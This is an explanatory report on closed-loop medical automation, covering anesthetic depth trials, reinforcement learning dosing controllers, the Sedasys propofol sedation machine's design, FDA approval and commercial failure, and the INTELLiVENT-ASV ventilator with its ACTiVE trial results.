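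Larger trials have tested the depth of anesthesia itself, without closed loops. BALANCED randomly assigned patients aged 60 and over to a BIS target of 50 (lighter anesthesia) or 35 (deeper). According to DataLookout, a site that tracks clinical trials, it found no evidence that lighter anesthesia reduced deaths within a year. But *Anaesthetic depth and delirium after major surgery*, a substudy of 515 of these patients, reported delirium in 19% of the lighter group and 28% of the deeper group. A year later, 9% of the lighter group and 20% of the deeper group did poorly on a cognitive test.

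This is the best evidence that depth matters, but it doesn't justify automation. The two groups differed in their targets, which anesthesiologists still choose under a closed loop. Those targets were also 15 points apart for the whole operation, whereas a closed loop moves about a sixth of the operation out of the deep range. Any effect of the closed loop on delirium is therefore likely to be much smaller than the 9 percentage points in the substudy.

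Trials that gave anesthesiologists a BIS monitor have had mixed results. In a 2013 Hong Kong trial of 921 patients, included in the meta-analysis *Shedding Light on Depth*, 15.6% had delirium with BIS guidance and 24.1% without. Investigators in a 2024 Canadian trial in heart surgery drew the opposite conclusion. In WashU's *Multicenter clinical study supports safety of deep general anesthesia*, they attribute delirium to other causes, such as pain and inflammation from the surgery.

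Research from 2026 mostly supports the skeptics. *Effects of EEG-guided anesthetic depth monitoring on delirium incidence* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2026) pooled earlier trials and found no significant reduction in delirium among elderly patients when anesthesiologists used brain-wave monitoring. *Influence of anesthetic agent and burst suppression on postoperative delirium* (Markus, Dorenbeck and colleagues, 2026) concluded that burst suppression, in which brain waves repeatedly go almost flat, as in very deep anesthesia, is probably a sign of a vulnerable brain and not a cause of delirium. If so, a controller that prevents burst suppression could improve the brain-wave recording without preventing delirium.

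*Bispectral Index-guided Anesthesia for Older Patients Having Noncardiac Surgery* (2026) is the largest of these trials, with 6,982 patients randomly assigned to two groups at 21 Chinese hospitals. Anesthesiologists adjusted the drugs to keep BIS between 40 and 60 in one group, and used their own judgment in the other, with the BIS display hidden. Within a year, 10.2% of the BIS-guided group and 10.0% of the other group had died, and complications were equally common.

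Average BIS was 47 with guidance and 46 without, so the trial provides little evidence about whether deep anesthesia is harmful. It does show that anesthesiologists already come close to the usual target on average without a BIS reading, so a better controller may have little to correct. But an average can hide swings in both directions, which a closed loop reduces. In the adult CONCERT-CL trial, for example, average BIS was 47.6 in both groups, although the automated group spent more time in range. A trial would have to show that those swings harm patients before steadier BIS could count as better care.

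Balanced-2, a randomized trial, may help clarify whether anesthetic depth affects delirium. According to its description on TrialX, a directory of clinical trials, earlier studies left out high-risk patients and followed the assigned treatment so loosely that the groups barely differed in depth. A closed loop could help researchers by keeping the two groups at different depths more reliably than busy anesthesiologists can.

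### Controllers that learn their own rules

Engineers choose the K values of a PID controller, whereas a reinforcement learning program learns its own dosing rule by trial and error, usually on simulated patients. It tries a dose, gets a reward or penalty depending on what happens to BIS, and gradually shifts toward doses that lead to higher rewards. The resulting rule can use many variables at once and respond in ways that a simple formula can't.

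*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Anesthetics Collaborative Control* (2025) describes reinforcement learning controllers as the most popular group of learned anesthetic controllers, and says the first of them made control more accurate and stable. It argues that a controller for a single drug can't meet clinical needs, and proposes several learning programs that cooperate to dose different drugs. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) applies reinforcement learning outside the operating room.

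BIS's weakness as a target remains when a program learns how to dose, since most rewards depend on BIS. The choice of reward also gives designers a new way to influence the dose. Suppose the penalty at each step is the distance between BIS and 50. Readings of 35 and 65 then both receive a penalty of 15, although one patient is too deep and the other may be waking up. If designers double the penalty for readings above 60, a reading of 65 receives a penalty of 30, and the program will learn to keep patients deeper to avoid such readings, while the anesthesiologist still sees a target of 50 on the screen.

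Some learned controllers could also keep changing after they go into use. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 8,532 registered studies, describes reinforcement learning as a policy that keeps updating based on patient feedback. Designers can prevent this by freezing the policy after training. If they don't, the controller will come to differ from the one regulators assessed, and an anesthesiologist's experience with it may go out of date.

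Most closed-loop trials still use simpler controllers. The same survey found 10 registered trials of closed-loop anesthesia and sedation guided by monitors such as BIS, including one of propofol in children's heart surgery.

### What regulators have authorized

Automatic control of exhaled gas is the most established of these technologies. GE introduced Et Control in Europe in 2010, and the FDA approved it on March 17, 2022, for patients aged 18 and over (*Et Control*, 2022). GE was then the only company with US approval for this kind of control in general anesthesia. The approval doesn't cover pumps that dose propofol based on BIS. Sedasys, which the FDA had approved earlier, delivered propofol for sedation, not general anesthesia.

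Closed-loop infusion has moved more slowly. *Regulatory challenges facing closed-loop anesthetic drug infusion devices*, a 2008 review, listed regulatory, business and clinical problems that companies would have to solve before they could sell such a product. After fifteen years of trials, Spataru and colleagues, who searched for studies up to November 2022, still called the technology a research tool with an uncertain balance of risk and benefit.

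Japan's drug and medical device regulator, PMDA, reviewed software from Nihon Kohden that controls propofol, remifentanil and rocuronium under an anesthesiologist's supervision. Hua and colleagues describe a Japanese trial of three-drug control in which sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation were all adequate for 87% of the time with automation and 65% with manual control.

In China, the manufacturer Veryark supplied CONCERT-CL for trials at hospitals in Beijing, Shanghai, Wuhan and elsewhere. Ethics committees approved the trials, but selling the closed-loop function for everyday use requires a regulator's permission.

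Anesthesiologists' organizations have not opposed closed-loop anesthesia. The American Society of Anesthesiologists told the FDA that the operating room would be a particularly safe place for these devices, and suggested that the agency classify them by how robust their sensors are (ASA, 2022). The robustness of BIS would be open to serious question under that standard.

Pump compatibility is also a practical obstacle. Infusion pumps from different makers use different commands, so each closed-loop system needs software written for a particular pump. Anesthesiology News' *New Universal Protocol Could Unleash the Full Potential of Closed-Loop IV Anesthesia* (2025) reports a prototype that translates a common set of commands for any brand, which would let a hospital add a controller to the pumps it already owns.

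## What happened when a machine sedated patients without an anesthesiologist in the room?

Sedasys was a machine that let a gastroenterologist and a nurse sedate patients with propofol without an anesthesiologist in the room. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, made it for colonoscopies and upper endoscopies, which are exams of the bowel and of the esophagus and stomach. In its main trial, fewer patients had low blood oxygen with Sedasys than with the usual sedatives, but more became too deeply sedated. The FDA refused to approve it in 2010 but approved it in 2013. It sold poorly, and Johnson & Johnson withdrew it in 2016.

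Nurses had long sedated these patients with midazolam and an opioid such as fentanyl. Propofol wears off faster, but its US label reserves it for people trained in general anesthesia, so patients who wanted it usually needed an anesthesia professional too. *Automation and Anesthesia* (Ready, 2015) describes an Ethicon-funded study of how often procedures included anesthesia services. The share rose from about 14% in 2003 to 30% in 2009, and more than two thirds of those services went to low-risk patients. One of the researchers called Sedasys "a patch" around the label, since it gave other clinicians access to propofol without changing the label.

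### Lowering the dose but not raising it

Closed-loop systems for general anesthesia can raise or lower propofol by themselves, but Sedasys could only lower it. According to the FDA's safety summary, the clinician entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated a loading dose from the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes and continued at the entered rate. It could then pause or reduce the infusion without anyone's approval, but it could not exceed the entered rate.

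For this reason, Lin, La Selva and colleagues (2017) say in *One year experience with computer-assisted propofol sedation for colonoscopy* that Sedasys was not a closed-loop system, although other writers have called it one. It was more like an insulin pump that can only suspend delivery. Both protect against too much drug, but a person has to step in when there is too little.

The machine also limited the clinician's control over the infusion rate. The starting rate could not exceed 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and clinicians had to wait three minutes between increases. Lin and colleagues add that no single increase could exceed 50, and that the rate could never exceed 200. Going from 75 to 200 therefore took at least three increases, with at least six minutes between the first and the last.

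The machine also checked how alert the patient was before allowing a dose increase. Every three to five minutes, a voice and a vibration prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. A slow squeeze, or none, suggested deeper sedation and limited further increases, so a patient could block a higher dose without knowing it. If a patient could not hear the voice or grip the handset, a clinician checked their responsiveness and entered the result.

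Clinicians could treat brief discomfort by pressing a button that gave an extra dose of 0.25 milligrams per kilogram, at most once every 90 seconds. For an 80-kilogram patient on 60 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the button delivers 20 milligrams in about 16 seconds. The regular infusion, at 4.8 milligrams a minute, would take more than four minutes to deliver that much. In the main trial, clinicians used the button in 77% of colonoscopies with Sedasys.

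A clinician could press the button to give an extra dose of propofol even when the patient had low oxygen, had stopped breathing or did not respond to the handset. The machine warned against an extra dose during a breathing alarm but did not block it, so a clinician could give one just after the machine had stopped the infusion for safety.

### A fall in oxygen saturation

Suppose the same patient's oxygen saturation falls from 97% to 87%, and the clinician has left the oxygen flow at its default setting.

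| Oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow, liters a minute | Propofol infusion |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2 | 4.8 mg a minute |
| 95% | 8 | 4.8 mg a minute |
| 92% | 8 | Paused, with a yellow alarm |
| 88% | 12 | Still paused |
| 87% | 12 | Still paused |

The machine gives more oxygen before it adjusts the drug, so a small dip in oxygen saturation can correct itself without waking the patient. At 87% saturation, the alarm is still yellow. If the nurse lifts the patient's chin and saturation recovers, the machine automatically restarts the infusion at a lower rate.

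When saturation falls to 85%, the alarm turns red and the infusion stays off until a person restarts it, even if saturation has returned to normal. The same rule applies when the machine detects that breathing has stopped, which can happen while saturation is still well above 85%. The saturation sensor is accurate to within about 2 percentage points in a still patient, so a reading of 87% could mean a true value of 85%.

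Low blood pressure also set off a red alarm, but the machine did not change the propofol dose, because it acted alone only on signs closely tied to oversedation. Propofol can lower blood pressure, but so can a vasovagal reaction, a reflex that slows the heart and widens the blood vessels. The FDA explains that reducing the drug may be the wrong response to such a reaction, so the physician had to find the cause and decide how to respond.

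### The trial

In 2007, researchers at eight sites randomly assigned 496 adults to Sedasys and 504 to midazolam with an opioid. In both groups, a nurse without training in general anesthesia gave the drugs under a gastroenterologist's direction. The staff and patients knew which method was in use.

The main measure combined how far oxygen saturation fell below 90% with how long it stayed there, counting only falls of more than 15 seconds. On this scale, a patient who spent 30 seconds at 85% would score 5 × 30 = 150. These are the FDA's figures:

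| Result | Colonoscopy, Sedasys | Colonoscopy, usual drugs | Upper endoscopy, Sedasys | Upper endoscopy, usual drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with low oxygen | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Average low-oxygen score | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients who stopped breathing for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Average recovery time, minutes | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

The difference in the low-oxygen score was statistically significant for colonoscopy but not for upper endoscopy. Two sites had far more low oxygen than the rest in both groups, but the colonoscopy result remained significant without them.

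Pauses in breathing were about as common with Sedasys as without it. Much of its advantage may therefore have come from the extra oxygen, which can keep saturation up in a patient who is breathing poorly. The comparison group had to receive at least 2 liters of oxygen a minute, but no machine raised the flow when saturation dropped. An advantage from extra oxygen would still benefit patients, but it wouldn't be evidence that Sedasys dosed propofol more safely.

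Twelve patients on Sedasys (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with five in the other group (1.0%). Some did not respond even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder muscle. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance, and the average time in deep sedation was about the same in both groups.

The groups received different drugs, so the trial can't separate the effect of the machine from the effect of propofol. It also had no group in which an anesthesiologist gave the propofol, which was the practice Sedasys would replace. Nobody in the Sedasys group had a serious adverse event, but with only 496 patients, the true rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 165.

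### From refusal to approval

On May 28, 2009, an FDA panel of outside advisers voted 8 to 2 in favor of approving the device with conditions. They unanimously wanted one member of a three-person team to do nothing but monitor the device and look after the patient's airway. They also asked for special training, a controlled launch and further study. Nobody seconded a proposal to exclude upper endoscopy.

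The FDA refused approval in 2010. It does not have to follow its panels, as The Pink Sheet's *J&J Appeals FDA "Not-Approvable" Letter For Sedasys Sedation System* points out. The agency concluded that the cases of unintended deep sedation did not support letting a wider group of clinicians give propofol. It also found the company's proposed training inadequate, partly because no study had tested whether the training improved patients' outcomes.

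The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the FDA's refusal to approve Sedasys. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists the society's objections: too little safety data, limits on how the device measured oxygen and carbon dioxide, and its inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness. In Tsikitas's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*, a company spokeswoman replied that the refusal did not mean the FDA had found the device unsafe or ineffective. She said the FDA's letter offered ways to win approval, such as more clinical studies.

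The company appealed, and the FDA commissioner's office let it challenge the refusal through a rarely used procedure, according to The Gray Sheet's *J&J’s Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod*. After further talks, the FDA approved Sedasys on May 3, 2013, for adults who were healthy or had only mild disease.

Approval required the person giving the sedation to be trained in propofol's effects on the heart and breathing, and to have no other job during the procedure. An anesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available, but did not have to be in the room. The FDA planned to use two studies to decide whether to drop the on-site requirement. A single confirmed failure to respond to an alarm in the 866-patient study, or a second rescue by an anesthesia professional in the 7,430-patient study, could keep it in place. Lin (2017), a review written after the withdrawal,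 still lists the requirement.

### The argument over safety

Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013) announced that the machine reduced the risks associated with oversedation. It based this claim on the low-oxygen results and did not mention that unintended deep sedation had been more common with Sedasys. The claim is defensible if the risk is low oxygen, but a reader could easily think it meant that fewer patients were too deeply sedated.

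The company also argued that a machine might be safer because it relied on vital signs rather than a person's hunch, according to New Pittsburgh Courier's *Healthcare innovation threatens anesthesiologists* (2015). Randy Hickle, the anesthesiologist who originated the concept, pointed to the dosing limits, automatic oxygen and alarms. He also noted that anesthesiologists typically use propofol for deep sedation, whereas Sedasys was meant to produce lighter sedation (Becker's ASC Review, *Sedasys launches computer assisted personalized sedation system*, 2014).

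Critics worried about what would happen after an alarm. The anesthesiologist Karen Sibert told Ready that propofol can be a "very treacherous medicine" and that complications can come on very quickly. Propofol has no antidote and its effect lasts four to eight minutes, so stopping the infusion doesn't immediately restore breathing. Sedasys also could not open a blocked airway or ventilate a patient with a mask.

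The best evidence on how often patients needed such help comes from Virginia Mason, a Seattle hospital that began using Sedasys in September 2014. In 2,677 colonoscopies over a year, two patients needed a mask for less than a minute. In one case the doctor called an anesthesiologist, but the patient recovered before the anesthesiologist had to act. Another 20 patients had milder drops in oxygen, which staff treated by lifting the chin and reducing or pausing the drug. Lin and colleagues found no serious adverse events related to sedation.

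Upper endoscopy was riskier than colonoscopy. Lin, La Selva and colleagues (2019) report in *Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation for Esophagogastroduodenoscopy Is Effective, Efficient, and Safe* that 6 of 926 patients briefly needed a mask, about nine times the rate for colonoscopy. Another 15 became markedly agitated because they had too little sedation. These results lend some support to the panel member who wanted to exclude upper endoscopy.

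Staff managed all of these episodes without lasting harm, which suggests that a trained team can handle the complications in low-risk patients. But the hospital had experienced doctors and an anesthesia professional in the building, so the results may not apply to a clinic with less experience or no such help nearby. Several of the researchers had also been consultants for Sedasys.

### Why it failed

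Johnson & Johnson announced the withdrawal of Sedasys in March 2016. Its subsidiary Ethicon said it wanted to focus on products with higher growth, according to Gapinski's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*. Johnson & Johnson had recently announced a restructuring of its medical device business, with about 3,000 job cuts. That helps explain the timing, but Sedasys would have been less likely to be dropped if it had sold well. Gizmodo's *Robot anesthesiologists lose their jobs* reports that only four hospitals were using it by mid-2015, and Lin puts US sales at ten systems or fewer. Sales understate its use somewhat, because Ethicon kept ownership of the machines at Virginia Mason and charged a fee for each case.

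Anesthesiologists' opposition probably hurt sales. Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* describes "tremendous pushback" over safety. Anesthesiologists also had an income to protect, although that doesn't make their safety concerns wrong. Virginia Mason had too few anesthesiologists to meet demand, and those it had supported the machine. Lin told Ready that the hospital probably could not have adopted it if they had been opposed. Anesthesiologists at hospitals without a shortage had less reason to support it.

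*Case study*, from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, also gives the small number of permitted procedures as a cause. This is less convincing, because Johnson & Johnson estimated that 15 million US patients were candidates for these procedures. Even if most were too ill for Sedasys, that market could have supported far more than ten machines.

Limits on dosing are a more plausible cause. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, give three reasons for the failure: the machine could only reduce sedation, it dosed too slowly for busy endoscopy units, and its approval allowed no more than moderate sedation. The machine's inability to increase sedation was a modest drawback, since a nurse could still raise the dose on the doctor's order. Slow dosing mattered most for upper endoscopies, which took 6.6 minutes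 on average at Virginia Mason, because the loading dose alone took three minutes.

The third reason may have mattered more, because many doctors were used to the deep sedation that anesthesiologists provide. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014), in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation*, warned that endoscopy frequently requires deep sedation. Doctors in the main trial rated Sedasys about 92 out of 100, against 76 for the usual drugs, but they were not comparing it with propofol given by an anesthesiologist.

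Sedasys's main attraction should have been its lower cost, but most of the savings would go to insurers and patients, while the hospital or clinic would pay for the machine. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) puts the price of sedation at $150 to $200 per procedure with Sedasys and $2,000 with an anesthesiologist.

Virginia Mason paid about $50 per case for the machine, or roughly $15,000 a month for about 300 procedures, and did not bill patients for it. Faster recovery reduced overtime in the recovery room, saving a little over $14,000 a month, which nearly covered the cost. A practice that employed anesthesia staff could instead bill insurers for their services and earn money from every sedation.

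Lin considers these incentives decisive. He was a consultant for Sedasys and had reason to prefer an explanation that didn't fault the machine, but evidence from abroad supports him. Anesthesia professionals usually give the propofol in countries that pay separate anesthesia fees, such as France, while sedation by nurses is more common elsewhere. The FDA's staffing rule also weakened the business case, since a clinic that bought the machine to do without anesthesia staff still had to keep someone nearby.

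The shortage that Sedasys was meant to relieve persists. In *Sedation in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, Bonura, Soriani and colleagues (2026) write that depending on anesthesiology staff for deep sedation with propofol is becoming unsustainable in many health systems.

When Sedasys closed, Virginia Mason kept its dosing and safety rules but used ordinary infusion pumps, with the nurse and the endoscopist controlling the drug. In an early comparison, patients recovered in 23 minutes on average, compared with 26 with Sedasys, and 2 of 490 briefly needed a mask. By August 2017, the hospital had used the method on more than 5,000 patients without a serious complication. These results suggest that an experienced team could get much of the benefit without buying the machine, but they don't prove that the automatic safeguards were unnecessary, because the groups came from different periods.

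## How much does an automated ventilator decide, and do patients recover sooner?

INTELLiVENT-ASV, the automated mode on Hamilton Medical's ventilators, can adjust nearly every ventilator setting from the time a patient is connected until staff remove the breathing tube. Clinicians choose the targets and limits, and only they decide when to remove the tube. The mode keeps some settings closer to recommended values and reduces staff work. But in ACTiVE, a trial that analyzed 1,201 patients, it did not get patients off the ventilator sooner than careful adjustment by hand.

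### How the ventilator chooses a breath

A certain amount of fresh gas has to reach the air sacs of the lungs each minute, and a ventilator can supply it in many small breaths or fewer large ones. Part of each breath, called dead space, reaches only the windpipe and large airways, where the blood can't take up oxygen. Small, fast breaths waste a lot of gas this way, while large, slow ones stretch the lungs more.

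INTELLiVENT-ASV chooses between them with a formula that began as an explanation of how people breathe without a machine. In 1950, Otis and colleagues assumed that the brain picks the breathing rate that takes the least muscular work. Mead later simplified their equation. van der Staay and Chatburn (2018), in *Advanced modes of mechanical ventilation and optimal targeting schemes*, give the result as

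f = (−1 + √(1 + 4π² · RC · V_A / V_D)) / (2π² · RC)

Here f is the number of breaths per second, V_A is the fresh gas that must reach the air sacs, in liters per second, and V_D is the dead space, in liters. RC, in seconds, is the resistance of the airways multiplied by the compliance of the lungs (how easily they stretch), and it indicates how quickly the lungs empty. The ventilator estimates RC from the gas the patient breathes out.

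Take a 70 kg adult with normal lungs who needs 5 liters of fresh gas a minute, or 0.0833 liters a second. The dead space is 0.154 liters and RC is 0.55 seconds, so

f = (−1 + √(1 + 39.5 × 0.55 × 0.0833 / 0.154)) / (19.7 × 0.55) = 0.237 breaths per second

At 14.2 breaths a minute, each breath must supply its share of the fresh gas and fill the dead space, which takes 5 / 14.2 + 0.154, or about 0.506 liters.

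The table shows the same calculation for two diseases. In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), inflammation makes the lungs stiff, so they empty quickly and faster, smaller breaths take the least work. In chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), narrowed airways make the lungs empty slowly, so slower, larger breaths take less work. The last column gives the median breath size that the ventilator actually delivered to patients who were not breathing for themselves, from *Feasibility study on full closed-loop control ventilation (IntelliVent-ASV™) in ICU patients*, a study of 100 patients in Toulon, France.

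| Lungs | RC, seconds | Breaths a minute | Breath size | Breath size per kg | Delivered in Toulon, per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.55 | 14.2 | 506 mL | 7.2 mL | 8.1 mL |
| ARDS | 0.35 | 16.6 | 455 mL | 6.5 mL | 7.5 mL |
| COPD | 1.2 | 10.5 | 628 mL | 9.0 mL | 9.9 mL |

The Toulon patients got larger breaths than the calculation gives, though the order is the same. The difference is probably due in part to their needing more gas per minute than the calculation assumes.

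If the patient with normal lungs took 20 breaths a minute instead of the formula's 14, each breath could be a fifth smaller, and the work would rise by only about 4%. Mead also worked out the rate that needs the least average force from the breathing muscles, which for this patient is about 21 breaths a minute of 388 mL each. According to *Evaluation of IntelliVent-ASV® and PS-SIMV Mode Using Ultrasound (US) Measurements*, INTELLiVENT-ASV also uses Mead's equation, to limit the pressure each breath adds to the lungs.

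In a trial published in 2000 by the ARDS Network, a US research group, fewer patients with injured lungs died when they received breaths of about 6 mL per kilogram instead of 12. Engineers had adopted the least-work formula almost a decade before research on breath size became intensive, originally to encourage patients to start breathing for themselves. Van der Staay and Chatburn argue that deciding what to optimize is much more important than deciding how. Van der Staay had helped present a rival method that gives smaller breaths, but the argument doesn't depend on that method. The manufacturer decides what to optimize, long before a clinician at the bedside sets a target.

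### Carbon dioxide and oxygen

The formula needs to know how much fresh gas the patient requires, and a separate part of the algorithm works this out from exhaled carbon dioxide. Suppose the exhaled reading is 50 mmHg and the middle of the target range is 40. If the body keeps producing carbon dioxide at the same rate, the level falls in inverse proportion to the fresh gas supplied, so the patient in the example needs

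5 × 50 / 40 = 6.25 liters a minute

With that figure, the least-work formula gives 16.4 breaths a minute of 536 mL each. The real controller adjusts continuously rather than jumping to a calculated value, but it moves in the same direction, toward faster, larger breaths.

The ventilator follows a different rule once the patient starts to breathe. Hamilton Medical's *Operator's Manual INTELLiVENT-ASV* (2024) defines a patient as active after at least five spontaneous breaths in a row, if some other conditions also hold. In the version tested in Toulon, the algorithm then aimed for a breathing rate instead of a carbon dioxide level. A patient who breathes very fast is probably working too hard and needs more help.

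Exhaled carbon dioxide is used to estimate the level in the blood, much as BIS is used to estimate unconsciousness. Hamilton Medical's *INTELLiVENT ASV faq troubleshooting quick guide* states that the two carbon dioxide levels can differ widely in lung disease. If a patient's exhaled reading is 42 and the target range is 35 to 45, the algorithm makes no correction, even if the blood level is 60. Staff can discover this only by testing a blood sample. They can then use a control called Target Shift to lower the target range so that the machine ventilates more. In Toulon, staff had to turn off the automatic control of ventilation for a day in two patients because the difference had grown and their blood had become severely acidic.

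The algorithm can also raise its carbon dioxide target when each breath takes high pressure to push in, because lowering the carbon dioxide level would strain the lungs further. Many intensive care doctors do the same. The algorithm doesn't raise the target when the patient's condition is entered as brain injury, because carbon dioxide widens the brain's blood vessels and can raise the pressure inside the skull.

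When oxygen saturation is low, the algorithm can raise the oxygen percentage or PEEP, the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. It sets both using tables from the ARDS Network that pair oxygen percentages with PEEP levels.

### Testing whether the patient can breathe alone

*ACTiVE*, The Bottom Line's appraisal of the trial, written for intensive care clinicians, describes a function called Quick Wean, which gradually reduces the ventilator's support. The ventilator lowers its target for gas per minute and allows exhaled carbon dioxide to be 5 mmHg higher than during full support, which strengthens the patient's drive to breathe. If breathing becomes too weak or stops, or if oxygen saturation falls, the ventilator restores the previous level of support.

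The ventilator can start a spontaneous breathing trial by itself when the patient is doing well enough. For about 30 minutes, it gives only 5 cmH2O of pressure to assist each breath and 5 cmH2O of PEEP. If the patient struggles, it ends the trial, restores the earlier support and records what happened. If the patient succeeds, a clinician decides when to remove the tube.

Researchers have also done some testing of this function in children. *Development and implementation of explicit computerized protocols for mechanical ventilation in children* describes a safety study in 15 children being weaned from ventilation. Those weighing at least 7 kg stayed in a "zone of respiratory comfort" about as well as with less automated modes.

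Dräger's SmartCare/PS automates only weaning. For patients who already start their own breaths, it raises or lowers the pressure that assists each breath. When the patient needs little help, it runs a breathing trial and displays a message if the patient seems ready to come off the ventilator. Staff set the oxygen and PEEP throughout, and all the settings for a patient who isn't yet starting breaths. A clinician therefore has to decide that weaning can begin with SmartCare/PS, whereas INTELLiVENT-ASV with Quick Wean checks for this from the start.

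### What clinicians set and can override

Staff enter the patient's sex and height, which the ventilator uses to estimate a suitable body weight, and select ARDS, chronic hypercapnia (long-term high carbon dioxide, common in severe COPD) or brain injury if one applies. This selection changes several settings at once. In The Bottom Line's account of the ACTiVE presets, a patient with normal lungs had an oxygen saturation target of 92–96% and an exhaled carbon dioxide target of 35–45 mmHg. For ARDS, the saturation target fell to 88–94% and PEEP rose from about 5 to between 8 and 16 cmH2O. For brain injury, the targets were a saturation of 95–99% and carbon dioxide close to 35 mmHg. For chronic hypercapnia, the carbon dioxide target was 45–55 mmHg.

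Besides overriding these presets, clinicians can control some settings manually and leave the rest automatic. Hamilton Medical's *INTELLiVENT-ASV Quick Guide* shows separate manual/automatic switches for gas per minute, PEEP and oxygen. Selecting brain injury or chronic hypercapnia turns automatic PEEP off, so clinicians have to set the pressure themselves for these patients, in whom a wrong setting is especially risky. For other patients, staff can set the highest and lowest PEEP that the algorithm may use, and a minimum oxygen level between 21% and 30%.

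Hamilton Medical rules out automatic control of ventilation when a lot of gas leaks around the tube or through a hole in the lung, because the machine can't measure what the patient receives. It rules out automatic control of oxygen and PEEP in patients who have been given intravenous dyes or who have abnormal hemoglobin, since either can make the oximeter's readings misleading.

In the Toulon study, staff used the mode for 392 patient-days, fully automated 95% of the time, and never had a medical need to switch to another mode. When they turned off a controller, it was usually because of a poor oximeter signal, which happened in seven patients, five of them in shock. A few cases involved information the ventilator lacked. In one patient with ARDS, for example, doctors wanted to set PEEP by hand according to the pressure across the lung itself.

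These results come from a single unit whose staff knew the system well. Hamilton Medical gave the unit's hospital a grant of €8,000 for the study's fees and insurance, and one of the investigators was the company's head of research. The study protocol required staff to turn off the ventilation controller in some situations, such as when breaths exceeded 10 mL per kilogram in a patient without COPD.

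### Does automation keep the settings better?

POSITiVE, a Dutch trial, compared automated and conventional ventilation in 220 people who had just had planned heart surgery. The researchers classed ventilation as optimal, acceptable or critical, based on breath size, airway pressure, exhaled carbon dioxide and oxygen saturation. De Bie, Neto and colleagues (2020) report in *Fully automated postoperative ventilation in cardiac surgery patients* that the automated group's share of time with optimal ventilation was 29.7 percentage points higher, which would be about 53 minutes over the three hours measured.

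With automation, time in the critical zone, where ventilation could injure the lungs, fell by only 2.5 percentage points, or four to five minutes, because patients spent little time there to begin with. Oxygen saturation below 85% was about a quarter as likely with automation, and patients started breathing on their own sooner.

As with closed-loop anesthesia, the main measure somewhat favors the machine, because the algorithm adjusts ventilation using several of the same readings that define the zones. Low oxygen and how soon they breathe on their own matter more to patients. People recovering from planned surgery usually have fairly healthy lungs and need a ventilator only briefly, so the trial provides little evidence about patients who need one for a week.

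In sicker patients, automation improved oxygen saturation but not the other measures. *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation* followed 24 people with ARDS for 48 hours. Oxygen saturation was in its optimal zone 78% of the time with automation and 44% without it. Breaths were slightly larger with automation, at 7.9 mL per kilogram against 7.2, and smaller breaths are better for injured lungs. The difference is small compared with the one in the ARDS Network's trial, and a study of 24 people can't show whether it does harm.

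### The ACTiVE trial

The ACTiVE trial tested whether better-maintained settings get patients off the ventilator sooner. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026), which JAMA first published online in December 2025, gives the results. Between October 2020 and June 2025, seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland enrolled adults who were likely to need ventilation for at least 24 hours, within an hour of its start. Staff used INTELLiVENT-ASV for half the patients and set the ventilator by hand for the rest. Botta and colleagues explain that the conventional group could not have any partly automated mode either, including SmartCare/PS.

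With so little time to ask for consent, the researchers randomized patients first and sought written permission within 72 hours. They didn't get it for 313 of the 1,514 patients, which left 1,201 to analyze. The two groups lost similar shares of patients (20% and 21%), and clinicians had no say in who was left out, so the exclusions probably didn't bias the result much.

The main outcome was ventilator-free days, meaning days alive and off the ventilator within the first 28. A patient who comes off for good after five days has 23 if they survive, but none if they die on day 20. Deaths count as zero so that a treatment doesn't look good just because patients die early and spend less time on the ventilator.

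Patients had a median of 16.7 ventilator-free days with automated ventilation and 16.3 with conventional ventilation. The difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.06). The table also includes figures from The Bottom Line.

| Result | Automated | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 602 | 599 |
| Median ventilator-free days | 16.7 | 16.3 |
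| Died within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Severe low oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Rescue treatment | 14.4% | 20.3% |

Low use of the assigned mode doesn't explain the lack of difference between the groups. The median patient spent 96% of ventilator hours in the assigned mode in the automated group and 100% in the conventional group. The groups also didn't differ in an analysis limited to patients who received their assigned treatment.

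Survivors spent 0.7 days longer on the ventilator with automation. The confidence interval ran from no difference to 1.4 days longer, so the difference could be due to chance, but the result doesn't suggest that automation shortened ventilation.

Severe low oxygen, severe high carbon dioxide and rescue treatment were all less common with automation. Rescue treatment mostly meant prone positioning, in which staff turn a patient face down to improve oxygen levels. None of these differences remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested. Without that correction, a trial that makes 15 independent comparisons has a better than even chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if the treatment has no effect. Staff also knew which mode each patient was in, which may have affected their decisions about turning patients face down. Automatic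 oxygen control could plausibly make severe low oxygen less common, and this deserves a trial designed to test it.

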